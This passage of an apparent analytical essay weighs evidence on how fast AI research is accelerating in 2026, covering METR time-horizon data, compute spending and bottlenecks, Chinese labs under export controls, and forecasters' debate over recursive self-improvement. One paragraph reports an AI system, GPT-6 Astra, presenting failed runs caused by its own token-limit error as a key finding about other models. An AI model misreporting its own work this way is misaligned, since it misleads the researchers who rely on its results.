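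Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). No measure of the hardware grew nearly as fast. The spending figures in the table come from Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, and the figures for total capacity come from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The last row is from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

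| Quantity | Growth in a year |
|---|---|
| Length of task that models complete half the time | 10-fold |
| World capacity for running AI agents | 4.6-fold |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold |
| World AI computing capacity | 2.6-fold |
| New capacity added each quarter | 2.5-fold |

Under a law Vinge invented in 1998, each tenfold gain in hardware would add the same fixed amount to what software can do. The law has failed badly if software is measured by the length of the tasks it can complete, but it still holds if software is measured by the logarithm of that length.

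The choice of scale matters for METR's results too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the earlier progress less impressive, but it doesn't explain the recent speed-up, because the best models were already beyond the 30-minute mark by March 2025, when they could do tasks of about an hour.

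A second measure shows a speed-up. OpenAI published data on how well 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, predicted a fixed sample of OpenAI's code after only their initial training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the prediction error. The error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The second line covers less than a year. A few much larger training runs, or more code in the training data, could account for part of the change.

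AI progress looks slower in the companies' own data. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates on METR's scale with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own work. The estimated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A gap is unsurprising because real research tasks are messier than test tasks, but this one is too large for 27 hours on METR's tests to be treated as 27 hours of a researcher's job.

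### How much AI speeds up AI research

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October studying Anthropic's data on its models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

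Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out how uncertain the doubling is. Different analyses of the tests give from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that the team had found most informative, so that competitors could not use it. The team saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check that finding.

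Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the study, calculated what a doubling would imply in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). If software speeds up and training compute doesn't, software progress must go perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, and she widened this to between 2 and 3. If researchers' work and compute for experiments matter equally, and compute stays on its old path, software progress rises only with the square root of researchers' effort. Their effort must therefore have risen by a factor of

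2^2 to 3^2, or 4 to 9.

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she settled on about 10. Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12. A tenfold gain in thinking for a twofold gain in progress is about what we would expect if compute for experiments were a serious but not absolute constraint.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that a twofold speed-up from labour alone rules out the strictest view of bottlenecks, under which extra thinking achieves very little until compute speeds up too. He still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later. That is fair, since a twofold speed-up is compatible with a limit only slightly higher.

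But labour may not have done it alone. A company whose researchers become several times as productive has every reason to give them more compute for experiments, and METR's finding about *training* compute does not exclude that. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

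If both inputs grow in the same proportion, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration. As a rough check, 55% of METR's 80% puts AI's share at 44%, and Tadepalli also estimates that it is below half. Tadepalli's estimate is quite likely right because Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year, though the company hasn't published how much of the increase went to experiments. If Tadepalli is right, the doubling is much weaker evidence against a compute bottleneck.

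### Choosing what to research

Models do much worse when a task calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI tested six models on its own work, including planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the required points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's general index of ability. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for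 their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

Poor judgement wastes compute, as an example from the previous round shows. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a small experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. It allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. With more chips, it would have repeated the same mistake on a larger scale.

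These results may understate how useful the models are at AI companies, because Epoch AI mostly studies AI rather than building it, and a developer can often tell from a test score whether a new training method works. Epoch AI has also partly automated the making of simple charts, which is part of its daily work. It dropped that task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart the first time.

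### Building more hardware

A company that wants more compute than it can rent has to wait for somebody to build it. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the waits:

| Total investment in compute | What it requires | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buying chips | about six months |
| $3 billion | a new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
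| $30 billion | a major upgrade to a chip factory | about 2 years |
| $300 billion | a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

The wait grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. Investors want to see what one stage earns before they pay for the next, so longer waits should slow the expansion. Epoch AI calculated that a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive in about 2035, instead of around 2030 as the trend at the time implied.

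The slowdown hasn't happened so far. OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI wrote that. The company has since committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some builders have also taken less time than usual. xAI, for example, finished the first stage of Colossus in 122 days.

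Part of the explanation is that the leading developers could expand into computing capacity that other companies had built. SpaceX, for example, rents some of its data centres to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI compute is still outside the leading developers, so they can continue to expand this way, but not for very long. If a company had a tenth of the world's AI compute and increased it fourfold a year while the total grew 2.6-fold, it would have all the world's AI compute in a little over five years. Several companies growing this fast at once would reach the limit sooner. To continue at that rate, they would then need the world to build computing capacity faster, and it already spends nearly $1 trillion a year on building it.

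Customers noticed the limits on computing power in March 2026. Some of Anthropic's heaviest users reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, and the company stopped certain outside programs from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, as demand for its coding assistant rose. Heim explained that ten times as many users, each using AI ten times as heavily, need close to a hundred times the compute. He described shortages throughout the supply chain, including memory chips, the clean rooms for making them, and gas turbines for power.

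Some of the delay came from suppliers' caution rather than engineering problems. According to Heim, the chipmaker TSMC could go bankrupt if it built a factory and then failed to keep it busy, and turbine makers had seen no growth for a decade. A more intelligent AI could perhaps design a better turbine, but it would still have to persuade somebody to build a factory to make it.

In 1998 Yudkowsky counted on nanotechnology to supply new computers almost at once. At the rate Li measured, the world's AI computing capacity grows tenfold in about two years and five months. That is very fast for heavy industry, but in a takeoff lasting only months, nearly all the progress would have to come from software.

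### The Chinese laboratories

US export controls restrict Chinese companies' access to the best AI chips, so their laboratories are something like a natural experiment in doing AI research with less compute. By Bogaart and colleagues' count, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

Even so, the best Chinese models are only some months behind the best public American ones. In 2025 Epoch AI expected that models anyone can download would probably trail the leading models by no more than a year, and the best downloadable models are now Chinese. One of them, GLM 5.3, used security fixes that had not yet reached users to develop attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

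This looks like a victory for insight over hardware, but a sevenfold shortage costs surprisingly little time when the whole field is moving so fast. If effective compute at the frontier grows 10.7-fold a year, as Astral Codex Ten estimated, a laboratory with equally good software and a seventh of the hardware will be behind by

ln 7 / ln 10.7 = 0.82 years, or about ten months.

A lag of some months is therefore roughly what the difference in hardware would predict by itself.

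The experiment is imperfect, though. Chinese developers can learn from American research and train their models on American models' answers, so they need fewer experiments than a laboratory working alone. National totals are also a poor guide to how much compute individual companies have, because most American compute doesn't belong to the leading developers either. Both points make Chinese laboratories look more efficient than they are. American companies also keep their strongest models private, so the real lag is longer than the gap between public models.

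Chinese laboratories also have more foreign chips than the official figures show. Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers brought $3 billion worth into China through Malaysia. That is less than Anthropic's average monthly spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule has since 19 November 2026 required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

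Moonshot, one of the leading Chinese developers, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). This is only a forecast, and Moonshot has an interest in the outcome. But its release pace after such a loss would be a better test of compute's effect than the lag behind American companies, because it would compare a laboratory with itself. If Moonshot kept its researchers and still released models half as often, that would be strong evidence that compute had been setting its pace.

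### How forecasters read the record

METR's study of Anthropic changed many forecasts. Davidson separated two questions that people were conflating. He became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. Even without further acceleration, he thinks full automation would make progress two to three times as fast.

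The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who ran the experiments on training data with Han, changed his mind more sharply. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

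Patel's main reason was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 AI could barely solve any problems from high-school competitions. In 2026 it took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Patel concedes that AI has shown little ability to ask deep new questions, but he thinks this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know whether a method works and can do without a theory of why. His example is the transformer, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented two years earlier by combining existing ideas. Current models are best at that kind of tireless search.

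A critic, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part of AI research is finding a measure worth improving and data that teaches the right thing. Patel answered in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that developers already have good measures, such as a model's error in predicting text it has never seen. He added that improvements tend to help with other tasks too, as when researchers built the transformer for translation and it turned out to be good at almost everything. This is a good answer for improvements to known kinds of training. The comparison with mathematics is weaker, because checking a finished proof takes little computing power, while testing a new training method at full scale can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks.

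Ege Erdil, who measured algorithmic progress with Besiroglu and now works at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In a conversation hosted by Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of a software explosion within three years on a roughly fixed pool of compute and data. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil accepts that better AI makes research more efficient, but doubts that anyone has enough evidence to say the feedback would continue through many orders of magnitude on the same chips. His median date for full automation is 2040. He still expects that during 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
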